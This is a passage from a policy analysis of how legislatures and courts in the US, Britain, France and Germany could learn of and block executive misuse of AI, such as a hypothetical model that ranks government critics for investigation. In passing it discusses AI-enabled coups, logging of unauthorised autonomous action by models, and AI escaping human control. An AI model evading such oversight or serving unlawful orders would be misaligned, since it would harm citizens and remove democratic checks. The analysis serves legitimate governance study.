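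Some defence money now bypasses the annual bills. In 2025, Congress provided about $150 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. The administration wanted $350 billion more for fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. The Senate Appropriations Committee has pushed back a little. Its *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of requested one-time money into the annual bill. The committee said it wanted stable funding, but the change also means the Pentagon must request the money again each year.

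Agencies can reprogram funds, which means shifting them to a purpose other than the one Congress was told about. The Pentagon usually asks the defence committees first, but it does so largely out of custom. In 2019 it moved $2.5 billion towards the border wall even though House committee leaders had refused, and the Supreme Court let the work go ahead while lawsuits continued.

Impoundment is a president's refusal to spend money Congress has provided. Under a 1974 law, the president may propose to cancel funds but must release them if Congress does not agree within 45 days of session. In August 2025 the administration proposed cancelling $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ended. The Supreme Court allowed it to keep withholding about $4 billion. A president cannot use impoundment to fund an AI programme, but can use it to cut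 off money for the people who oversee one. Impoundment also makes bargains between Congress and the president unreliable. For example, Congress might fund a surveillance system and its auditors in the same bill, and the president might then spend only the money for the system.

AI may weaken Congress's power of the purse. An executive that wanted to read a million citizens' messages once needed thousands of analysts, and therefore a budget large enough to attract notice. If an agency already pays for a capable model, using it on a new target may cost too little to require a new appropriation. Congress's control over money is therefore more effective at blocking computing centres, weapons and new agencies than new uses of systems it has already funded.

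### Subpoenas, confirmations and impeachment

From January the opposition will chair the House and Senate committees and can demand documents and testimony. Enforcing a subpoena against the executive is slow. Congress can refer a defiant official for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue, as the House did after it subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office.

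Congress can get information more easily from AI companies than from executive agencies, because the companies have no executive privilege of their own to assert. A committee can ask them for contracts, correspondence and records of what an agency wanted the model to do. But they may hold few records of how the agency used the model, since government contracts often forbid them to keep the data. Classification can keep even the contract from most of the public. For covert action, the law lets the president limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders, who cannot freely tell their colleagues.

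The Senate can also refuse to confirm officials, which gives 54 senators real influence over who becomes the Pentagon's general counsel, test director or inspector general. But if the Senate rejects a nominee, the president can usually fill the post with an acting official for 210 days, or longer while another nomination is pending. Withholding confirmations to change a policy has a poor record. Senator Tommy Tuberville held up hundreds of military promotions for most of 2023 over the Pentagon's abortion travel policy, but the policy did not change.

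No Senate has convicted an impeached president. In the closest recent attempt, in February 2021 after the attack on the Capitol, seven Republicans joined every Democrat, but the 57 to 43 vote was ten short of the two-thirds needed. The new Senate would need 13 Republicans to convict. An abuse of AI would probably have to be blatant and well documented to persuade that many, whereas a House majority could impeach over something much less clear, only for the Senate to acquit.

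### War powers

In 1973 Congress tried to deal with presidents who act first by passing the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. It requires the president to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if a safe withdrawal takes longer, unless Congress has authorised the fighting. It also allowed Congress to order them home sooner by a concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each chamber and which the president cannot veto.

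The Supreme Court removed most of the force of that last provision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The House alone had voted to overturn an official decision that let a foreign student, Jagdish Chadha, stay in the country. The Court held that when Congress changes anyone's legal rights or duties, both chambers must pass the measure and present it to the president. Most lawyers accept that this makes a concurrent resolution to end a war unenforceable. Congress can use a joint resolution instead, but the president can veto it, so the votes needed to stop an unwilling president rose from 218 in the House and 51 in the Senate to 290 and 67.

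In 2019, Congress passed a joint resolution against US involvement in Yemen, and in 2020 it passed one against hostilities with Iran. Trump vetoed both. The Senate's attempts to override the vetoes failed, with 53 and 49 votes in favor.

The votes of early 2026 did not even get that far. They followed the US raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January and the start of the war with Iran on 28 February.

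| Date | Chamber and subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Senate, to take up a Venezuela resolution | Advanced, 52–47 |
| 14 January | Senate, objection that the Venezuela resolution did not qualify for fast-track treatment | Upheld, 51–50, which stopped the resolution |
| 22 January | House, Venezuela | Failed on a tie, 215–215 |
| 4 March | Senate, first vote on the Iran war | Failed, 47–53 |
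| 5 March | House, first vote on the Iran war | Failed, 212–219 |

Five Republican senators voted to take up the Venezuela resolution, but two of them changed sides within a week after assurances from the administration. Vice President Vance then broke the tie to sustain an objection that no hostilities were under way. Administrations have long read "hostilities" narrowly, as Obama's did over Libya in 2011. The two House measures were concurrent resolutions, so under *Chadha* they would probably not have bound the president even if they had passed.

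Congress was still arguing about the war in June, when it came up in debates before the House Armed Services Committee approved the annual defense bill (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The new majorities could probably pass a resolution like these, but they would be 35 votes short of overriding the veto in the House and 13 short in the Senate.

### The fiscal 2027 defence act

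The National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, is the main law in which Congress sets rules for the military. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it as one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year. It authorises spending but does not supply the money, so if it failed, the Pentagon could mostly carry on under its appropriations and its own AI rules. It is useful as a check because the president wants to sign it, so Congress can attach a limit that he would veto as a separate bill.

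The previous year's act shows what Congress tends to ask for. It passed the Senate 77 to 20 and put direct pressure on Hegseth (The Washington Times, 2025). It withheld a quarter of his office's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over documents, including unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of them meant to speed up adoption.

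Congress required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026 to plan for advanced AI, including AGI, and to report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. By the end of June 2026, no public document showed whether it existed, though the Pentagon had no duty to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing, and Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even one or a few members of Congress could help keep the committee going.

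Another provision requires a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models by June 2027 and assessments of major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Research systems that nobody has deployed operationally are also exempt. The threshold makes sense for an auditor with limited time, but it could exclude a powerful system used by a small group, which is what an AI-enabled coup would need. For example, it would miss the ranking model if a dozen people in one intelligence office used it to pick targets for investigation.

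The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June, would go further by writing the senior review of autonomous weapons into law, according to Arms Control Today. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

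Much of this came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it into the base text. A bill text that Coons published (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require operators to keep a means to deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". The committee also took up parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly that would keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A limit that both parties support is more likely to survive, since a president has less to gain from fighting it.

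The defense secretary can rewrite or rescind Directive 3000.09 alone. Putting the review into statute would fix that weakness, but the reviewers would still work under the secretary. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to make sure the weapons work, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The Senate text is less specific about protecting Americans from domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals were, according to Arms Control Today. Its rules on target selection and the law of armed conflict do little to protect someone whom a model has moved to the top of a list for investigation. The Senate Armed Services Committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, and according to the committee's summary, the bill permits a new combatant command for them.

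The House bill would have made the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, including planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, but the Pentagon would write them itself. A House Armed Services Committee list of proposals put this policy update next to a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Many of the amendments in the committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1* are only requests for reports and briefings.

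The House passed its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) in July by 216 votes to 212 (Carter 2026, *Mike Rogers backs House NDAA as Ndaa passes 216-212*). Two members changing sides would have produced a tie and defeated it. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put robust limits on military use of AI in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

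The House compromise text is dated 8 December. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) deal with AI only in narrow ways. They include a pilot programme for securing the data in AI systems, a plan and report on drone-centred army formations, and autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, which come from the House's *H. R. 8800* (2026). One section covers the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, which could help outsiders a little.

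In those titles, Congress also gave up most of the Senate's limits on particular funds. The Senate bill, U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), had six sections with such limits in its procurement and research titles, some of which applied until the Pentagon delivered a report. Two restricted the travel money of the under secretary for research and engineering, who sits on the first review of autonomous weapons. The same titles of the compromise keep only one of the six, an extension of existing limits on research collaboration with certain academic institutions. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) had identified such travel restrictions as a feature of the Senate version. They are a small penalty, but they take effect without another vote, whereas a request for a briefing carries no automatic penalty.

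The previous act put its rules on weapons waivers and AI models in the later titles, on general provisions and cyberspace. The exact wording of the Senate's framework in those titles matters more than whether it appears at all. If the statute requires the senior review, a secretary who abolishes it by memo breaks the law. If the secretary may waive the review and tell the committees within 30 days, as now, Congress still needs two-thirds of both chambers to reverse the decision. A ban on launching nuclear weapons by AI would be firmer, because it does not depend on a reviewer who could be replaced. However, presidents of both parties have said in signing statements that they will not treat some limits on their military powers as binding.

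The Senate committee also wanted an oversight board and regular briefings to supervise the Pentagon's purchases of shares in private companies, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026). This oversight would matter for AI if the government moved from buying models to owning part of the companies that make them.

### Logs, auditors and technical staff

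Most proposals to strengthen Congress are meant to help it learn what the executive is doing. Logs of how agencies use AI are the most promising source. The defence bills are narrower. The Senate's repository would collect failures and near misses, so it would not cover a system that faithfully carried out an unlawful order. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill (2026) on frontier models would have incidents such as unauthorised autonomous action disclosed to the Defense Department. That would help catch a dangerous model, but it would not show Congress what the executive is doing.

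A log meant to catch abuse would have to include refused requests, and the agency must not be able to edit it. The objection is that a complete record of what military intelligence asks its models would be valuable to foreign spies. Congress could reduce the risk by leaving the logs on government systems and giving auditors a right to search them, as long as the agency could not delete entries first.

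The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, is the obvious body to audit the executive branch's use of AI. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can start the removal process. The office has a legal right to agency records and can sue to get them, but it cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. An AI audit law that kept this exception would miss many of the most important uses of AI.

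Congress also needs staff who can understand the records. It had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when a new Republican majority closed it and cut House committee staff by about a third. The Government Accountability Office has built up a science and technology team since 2019, but the committees still depend heavily on what agencies and companies tell them. Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment at its former budget of roughly $22 million a year would cost about one fifty-thousandth of the House's $1.15 trillion defence bill. Staff could use AI to search the logs, preferably a model that the agency under investigation does not run.

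All of these reforms help with the first of the four tests, learning of the decision in time, but they don't add any votes in Congress. If the new House found clear evidence in a log that an agency was ranking the president's critics, it could hold hearings and refuse funding, but passing a ban over a veto would still require the votes of 35 House Republicans and 13 Republican senators. The evidence might win some of them over, but the pipeline vote suggests that it would have to be strong.

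A better design would make the executive need Congress's continued agreement. A statute could allow a class of AI use for two years, give auditors access to the logs, and forbid spending on it afterwards unless Congress renewed the permission. If Congress did nothing, policy would then return to 3 on the scale above, and the median House member would decide again. However, deadlock could shut down a legitimate system that soldiers or tax officials depend on. The president would also have to sign such a law, so Congress would probably have to attach it to a defence or spending bill.

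Congress put an expiry date on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies and also picks up some of Americans' messages. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, while the intelligence agencies warned of the danger of a lapse. The 2024 renewal added some restrictions on FBI searches but widened the range of companies that must help. The deadlines forced a debate and led to some concessions, but they never ended the programme.

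## What parliaments in Britain, France and Germany can block

Unlike a US president, a British prime minister or German chancellor normally leads the majority in the elected chamber. *Strengthening democratic control of UK war powers* (White, 2024) quotes the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot, who saw a "nearly complete fusion" of executive and legislative power in Britain. A prime minister with a loyal majority is in effect the only person with a veto. The people best placed to stop that leader from misusing AI are colleagues who often owe the leader their posts.

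### When the majority refuses

Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in 2024, so more than 80 of its MPs would have had to vote with the opposition to defeat the government. A year later, over 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment to block cuts to disability benefits, and ministers dropped the main cut on the day of the vote. Those MPs were dealing with a published bill and hearing from angry constituents, but few MPs would hear anything about a classified AI programme.

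The Commons last brought down a government in 1979, by one vote. Since then, prime ministers have had more to fear from their own parties. Boris Johnson won a confidence vote among Conservative MPs in June 2022, but a month later dozens of ministers and aides resigned and he had to announce his departure.

German chancellors usually also need the support of a second party. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, the junior partner in Angela Merkel's coalition, refused to let the armed forces arm their leased Heron drones. The drones stayed unarmed until after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. This is a good precedent for AI because a coalition partner stopped a military technology that the defence ministry wanted and that needed no new law.

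Removing a chancellor is harder because the Bundestag, Germany's elected chamber, must elect a successor in the same vote. Friedrich Merz's coalition won 328 of the 630 seats in 2025, so 13 members could defeat it on an ordinary vote by siding with the opposition. To replace Merz, at least 14 would have to defect and agree on a candidate with every opposition member, from the Left party to the far-right AfD.

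In France, the National Assembly can dismiss the prime minister but not the president, who commands the armed forces. It voted out Michel Barnier in December 2024 and François Bayrou nine months later, and President Macron stayed in office both times. Removing a president requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber and then a two-thirds vote of both sitting together.

Second chambers can constrain the executive mainly when it needs a new law. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year. The French government can ask the National Assembly to overrule the Senate on ordinary laws. Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, can block constitutional amendments and many laws that affect the states. None of the three chambers has a vote on how a defence ministry uses an AI model it already owns.

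The Bundestag has some say over what the defence ministry buys, because by long practice its budget committee must approve defence contracts above €25 million. But a software licence might cost less than that, and a new use of an existing system would probably need no approval, as with Congress's power of the purse.

### Consent to the use of force

None of the three parliaments has a general right to vote on how the armed forces use AI. The closest parallel is the rules for sending forces into combat. In evidence to a House of Commons committee, Sebastian Payne grouped France with the United States, because in both countries the president effectively decides. He put Germany, with its "parliamentary army", at the other extreme.

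In **Germany**, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in July 1994 that the government must obtain the Bundestag's approval for any deployment of armed forces, in principle beforehand. *Für eine Stärkung des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes*, by a commission at a Hamburg peace research institute, notes that in 2009 the court held this requirement to be part of the core of the constitution, which European integration cannot alter.

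The Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 sets out the procedure:

1. The government submits a request that states the mission's purpose, area, legal basis, maximum troop numbers, cost and duration.
2. The Bundestag accepts or rejects the request. It cannot amend it.
3. If the danger is imminent, the government may act first, but must then ask for approval and end the mission if the Bundestag refuses.
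4. The Bundestag can withdraw its consent later.

Governments usually get these requests approved. Their success rate may understate the rule's effect, since a chancellor is unlikely to propose a mission that the coalition partner would reject. But a chancellor can also pressure the majority. In November 2001, Gerhard Schröder combined the vote on sending troops against al-Qaeda with a vote of confidence in himself. Members of his coalition who opposed the deployment had to choose between accepting it and bringing down their own government. He won with 336 votes, two more than he needed.

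In **France**, Article 35 of the constitution requires the government to inform parliament within three days of the start of a military intervention abroad. Parliament may debate the intervention but does not vote on it at that stage. If it lasts more than four months, the government needs parliament's authorisation to extend it.

By the time the French parliament votes on extending a military intervention, refusing is difficult. France intervened in Mali in January 2013, and when the Assembly approved the extension in April by 342 votes to none, thousands of French soldiers were already there. Article 35 of the constitution requires no further vote, and French forces stayed in Mali until 2022. German mandates normally run for a year or less, so the government has to return to the Bundestag for each renewal.

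**Britain** has no law requiring parliamentary approval for military deployments. Ministers deploy forces under the royal prerogative, a set of powers inherited from the Crown. Since the Commons voted on the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a convention has developed that MPs should have an opportunity to debate before the government commits troops, except in an emergency. Fallon (2016), then defence secretary, told Parliament that the government would not put the convention into law because he wanted to preserve flexibility and keep such decisions out of the courts.

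The convention constrained the government in August 2013. David Cameron asked the Commons to support strikes on Syria after a chemical attack, and lost by 285 votes to 272. Rebels from both parties in his coalition helped defeat him. He could legally have gone ahead, but he told MPs that "the Government will act accordingly". Oxford University Press' *Military Action in Syria* quotes this as evidence that he felt bound by the vote.

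In April 2018 Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria, also after a chemical attack, without first asking Parliament, which was in recess. She told MPs afterwards that the decision was hers to make and that their job was to hold her to account for it. Strong (2023), in *Does Parliament decide on war?*, points out that she faced almost no consequences. Many of her critics agreed with the strikes, which had gone well and were over by the time she spoke to MPs.

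Strong concludes that a vote depends on the prime minister's beliefs, the balance within and between the parties, MPs' memories of earlier wars and the type of operation. Those factors help predict what a particular government will do, but they also mean that the convention settles little by itself. In January 2024 Rishi Sunak bombed the Houthis in Yemen without a prior debate and said he was following the convention.

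The convention is weaker still when an ally does the fighting. On 2 March 2026, Starmer told MPs in *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* that he had already let the United States use British bases for "defensive" strikes on Iranian missile sites. Three weeks later, as the permission widened to sites threatening the Strait of Hormuz, the Liberal Democrats demanded a vote in *Starmer permission for US use of British bases must have Parliamentary vote* (2026). When an MP asked the government to commit to seeking prior approval for such operations, Carns, a defence minister, replied in *Military Operations* (2026) that the government considers each request case by case. If the government treats bombers this way, an ally that ran military AI from a British data centre would probably not need Parliament's approval either.

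The UK Parliament's *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill*, a private member's bill, would have required parliamentary approval for British deployments and for foreign use of British bases. Such bills rarely become law without the government's help. White would start with a resolution of Parliament giving MPs a right to stop military action and to read the attorney general's full legal advice, but Strong doubts that a non-binding resolution would change much. Strong also warns that a statute would need heavy caveats and could move political arguments into the courts.

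### Cyber operations and AI with no troops

Germany's requirement for parliamentary consent appears much weaker when soldiers operate from within Germany. The 2005 Act applies when soldiers take part in armed operations or when the government should expect them to. *Cyberoperationen der Bundeswehr* (2022), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), states that only a fraction of offensive cyber operations would meet that test. It also notes that no ordinary statute governs the armed forces' cyber operations. If the Bundestag has approved a mission, the forces can carry out cyber operations within that mandate. German military hackers reportedly broke into an Afghan mobile phone company in 2015 to find a kidnapped aid worker, though the government has not confirmed it.

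Under the reasoning of a 2008 Constitutional Court ruling, German soldiers might need a parliamentary mandate to use an AI model that picks targets and sends them to an ally's bombers, even if they did so from an office in Bonn. The case concerned German crews who flew over Turkey in unarmed NATO surveillance aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003. The court ruled that the government should have asked parliament for consent, because there was a real prospect that the crews would become involved in armed conflict. The argument for a mandate is harder to make if the software runs with hardly any soldiers involved, since the Act is about soldiers.

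The Bundestag can also lose its chance to block a mission that ends quickly. In 2011 German military aircraft evacuated people from Libya before members could vote. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2015 that the government had to inform members fully, but did not need their approval for a mission that was already over. A cyberattack by AI agents could be over in minutes. The government can act without prior approval only when danger is imminent, which would not cover an attack planned for months, but members could challenge such an attack only if they found out about it.

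In France, the government would decide whether an operation with no troops abroad counted as an "intervention". Article 35 doesn't define the word or mention cyber operations. Even if the government notified parliament, a short attack would end before the vote required at four months. A long campaign might also avoid a vote if the government treated each attack as a new operation.

In 2016 Mordaunt, then a British defence minister, declined to say whether MPs would debate the use of offensive cyber capabilities in advance. She said the government did not propose to define when it would consult Parliament about particular capabilities (*Electronic Warfare*). *Mind the Gap* reports that special forces are exempt from the convention of consulting Parliament. Fallon also excluded British personnel embedded in foreign forces, which would cover a British officer who ran an American targeting system.

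These rules on force would not apply to the ranking model either if the government used it at home. Germany limits domestic military operations to a few emergencies named in the constitution, but the armed forces may give other authorities administrative assistance that falls short of such an operation. A defence ministry that lent the model to the police might well describe the loan as administrative assistance.

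### Emergency powers

France gives its leader the most freedom in an emergency. Under Article 16, the president can take whatever measures the circumstances require if there is a grave and immediate threat to the nation and the constitutional authorities can no longer function normally. The president must consult the prime minister, the heads of both chambers and the Constitutional Council, but does not need anyone's consent. While these powers are in use, Parliament sits automatically and the president cannot dissolve the National Assembly.

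After 30 days, the head of either chamber, 60 deputies or 60 senators can ask the Council whether the conditions still hold. After 60 days, the Council must examine them without being asked. Its published opinion would embarrass a president who ignored it but would not end the emergency.

Charles de Gaulle is the only president to have used Article 16. He invoked it on 23 April 1961 during a generals' revolt in Algiers. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the emergency powers until 29 September. A president in the same position today could in theory order agencies to pool their data and have an AI model analyse it, long before the Constitutional Council had any duty to review the use of those powers.

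Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that do almost anything an act of Parliament could do, including requisitioning property. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act. No government has used these powers. The act's safeguards do little good if the government can choose another emergency law. In the pandemic, ministers relied on public health law instead, and often brought rules into force before MPs had voted on them.

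The drafters of Germany's constitution had in mind the Weimar Republic, whose president ruled by emergency decree in its last years. To declare a state of defence, the government needs the Bundesrat's consent and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundestag. If the Bundestag cannot meet, a committee of 48 members from the two chambers takes its place. The government must withdraw soldiers deployed against an armed uprising if either chamber demands it. The two-thirds threshold protects against a chancellor with a bare majority, but less so when the main parties agree that the danger is real.

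### What intelligence committees can see

Most members of these parliaments will never see classified records of how an agency uses AI. They rely on a few colleagues who can.

Britain's nine-member Intelligence and Security Committee normally looks at operations only after they have ended, and ministers can withhold information from it. Before publishing a report, the committee must send it to the prime minister, who can remove sensitive material. Boris Johnson received its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but it was not published until July 2020, after he had won a general election.

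The committee also oversees the National Cyber Force, which carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations, and shares that oversight with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office. Heappey (2021), a defence minister, said so in *National Cyber Force*, in answer to a question about the force's possible use of its tools against British nationals. Outsiders can learn little about the force's operations, for which *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) reports an "almost complete lack of primary evidence". The force funded the book, in which one of its officials suggests that Britain should reconsider some of its published principles for such operations.

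France's parliamentary delegation on intelligence has four members from each chamber. It has no right to information about the intelligence services' methods or current operations. This is a serious limit because the services have been allowed since 2015 to run algorithms over communications data to look for terrorist threats. Parliament extended the technique to foreign interference in 2024, on a trial basis.

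The German oversight panel can demand files, question staff and enter the premises of the three federal intelligence services. But the armed forces have their own military intelligence branch, which the defence committee and the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces oversee instead. *Defizite der Kontrolle des militärischen Nachrichtenwesens der Bundeswehr*, a paper by interface, describes that branch as a central example of intelligence work outside the normal system of control. If the ranking model belonged to military intelligence, the panel with the strongest powers would have no authority over it.

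The German government sometimes withholds information even from members of parliament who could read it in a secure room. In *Militärische Cyber-Operationen* (2021), its reply to opposition members, the government accepted that cyber operations fall under the same constitutional rules as other military force. It put its answer about operations during approved missions in a classified annex. It would not say, even in classified form, whether its forces or spies practised finding weaknesses in enemy systems.

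A quarter of the Bundestag's members can force an inquiry even if the majority opposes it, which takes 158 votes in the chamber elected in 2025. The AfD won 152 seats, and the Greens and the Left won 149 between them. To open an inquiry into the executive's use of AI, the Greens and the Left would need votes from the AfD or the governing parties.

### The exemptions for defence and national security

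The European Union's AI Act leaves these gaps open because it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, including private contractors working for intelligence agencies. France was among the governments that pressed for a broad exemption. Supporters argue that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and that a public register of military systems would help those states' enemies.

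The exemption depends on how the system is used. The Act prohibits a police force from using the ranking model to predict, solely from profiling, who will commit crimes. But a security service could run the same model on the same people and say it was protecting national security. If the service then passed the system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply. An official who wanted to avoid the Act would therefore try to keep the work inside the security service and pass on only the names.

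The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain and the EU signed in September 2024, does not cover national defence. States also do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Critics can cite that requirement, but it does not create an approval stage or give parliaments a right to information.

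### British, French and German policy in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails he wants other countries to accept: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" along these lines during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The government's AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

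These proposals are mostly about AI that escapes control and companies that hide the risks. In his statement, Burnham said elected governments should shape AI's future, but he did not mention the government's own military or intelligence systems. A model that carried out a minister's unlawful order would satisfy a demand for human control. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, but he will chair it, so it cannot serve as a check on him. In the same statement, he promised to pass a cybersecurity bill, but no law on the state's use of AI.

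Britain's rules on military AI are internal policy. A Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 makes senior officers responsible for the ethical risks of AI, and the ministry could revise it without asking Parliament. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors with weapons.

France says it will not field fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its defence ethics committee supported that position in 2021 but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. Since 2024, a defence AI agency has built up the defence ministry's in-house expertise and computing power, and in January 2026 the ministry announced an agreement for models from the French company Mistral. Relying on a domestic supplier protects France from a foreign veto, but it may leave the company less able to refuse its own government.

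German governments have long rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are wholly beyond human control, but the armed forces are acquiring attack drones that use AI to navigate and track targets. In all three countries, the promise to keep humans in charge of lethal force is a government position, and a later government could drop it without a vote in parliament.

The table below applies the four tests to a secret military or intelligence use of AI that needs no troops abroad, no new law and no large new contract.

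| Test | Britain | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns in time | Unlikely. The intelligence committee mostly sees past operations. | Unlikely. Notice within three days applies only if the government calls it an intervention. | Possible for the intelligence services, less likely for military intelligence. |
| Has the power to stop it | Yes, but only by passing a law or threatening to remove the government. | Partly. The Assembly can remove the prime minister, but the president keeps command. | Yes if soldiers take part in armed operations. Otherwise by law or by threatening the coalition. |
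| Has reason to use it | Weak under a large, loyal majority, stronger if the leader has become a liability. | Strong if the president's opponents control the Assembly, weak if allies do. | Moderate, because a coalition partner has its own voters to answer to. |
| Is obeyed | Probably. Cameron accepted defeat in 2013 without a legal duty to do so. | Probably by the prime minister, less certainly by a president using Article 16. | Probably. The consent rule is law, and the Constitutional Court has enforced it against governments. |

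## What courts can block

A plaintiff with a good case needs to persuade only one judge to stop the executive, while a legislator needs a majority. US federal judges hold office for life, so they risk less by ruling against a president than members of the president's party do by voting against one. The courts' main weakness is that they cannot act until someone sues, and suits over secret programmes often fail before any judge considers whether the programme is lawful.

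### From complaint to ruling

Suppose a journalist suspects that an American intelligence agency has used the ranking model to put her on a list for investigation. To sue, she must first show standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the agency caused and that a court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), journalists, lawyers and human rights groups challenged surveillance under Section 702. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing because they could not show that the government would intercept their own messages. The journalist would probably lose for the same reason, unless someone leaked the list.

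The journalist then needs evidence of how the model ranked her. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) uses the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for national security AI, because even the designers cannot fully explain the model and official secrecy surrounds it. A judge could partly get around the lack of explanation by having experts run the same version of the model on her file with her criticism of the government removed. If her rank fell, she would have better evidence of bias than most plaintiffs can get about a human official. But the agency would need to have kept that version and be made to hand it over.

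The government may refuse to disclose evidence by invoking the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), when widows of men killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The justices accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed almost nothing about the secret equipment on board.

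Courts also decline to answer "political questions", which they think the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that US missiles had destroyed. The same year, a trial judge dismissed a suit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, to have his son removed from a list of people to be killed. A US drone killed al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011. A court would therefore probably not review an AI system's choice of a target abroad. The journalist has a better chance, because judges regularly decide claims about searches and free speech at home.

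Even then, a challenger has to overcome judicial deference, the courts' practice of accepting the executive's judgment, especially on national security. Rozenshtein thinks courts defer almost automatically when the government cites both an emergency and national security, though he acknowledges famous exceptions.

Finally, the journalist needs a remedy before the damage is done. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which halts a policy while the case continues. But in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that judges generally may not give such orders to protect people who are not part of the case, so the journalist might get her own name off the list while everyone else's stayed on. To protect the others, she would have to bring a class action or persuade the judge to set aside the agency's decision.

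### Jackson's three categories

If a court does decide whether a president had the power to act, it usually starts with Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown* (1952), the steel seizure case. Jackson agreed with the majority that Truman had acted unlawfully, but wrote separately to explain how a president's power depends on what Congress has done.

| What Congress has done | The president's position | An order deploying AI |
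|---|---|---|
| Authorised the act, expressly or by implication | Strongest. The order fails only if the Constitution forbids it. | Use a model to search foreigners' messages collected under Section 702 |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | A "zone of twilight", where the result depends on circumstances | Run the ranking model on personal data bought from commercial brokers |
| Forbidden it, expressly or by implication | Weakest. The president needs a constitutional power that Congress cannot limit. | Have a model listen to Americans' calls without the court order that surveillance law requires |

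Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category, where presidential power is weakest, because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a similar power in 1947. If the fiscal 2027 defence act requires a senior review of autonomous weapons, a president who skips the review would fall into the same category. If the act only asks for a report, the president remains in what Jackson called the "zone of twilight", where the division of power between president and Congress is uncertain.

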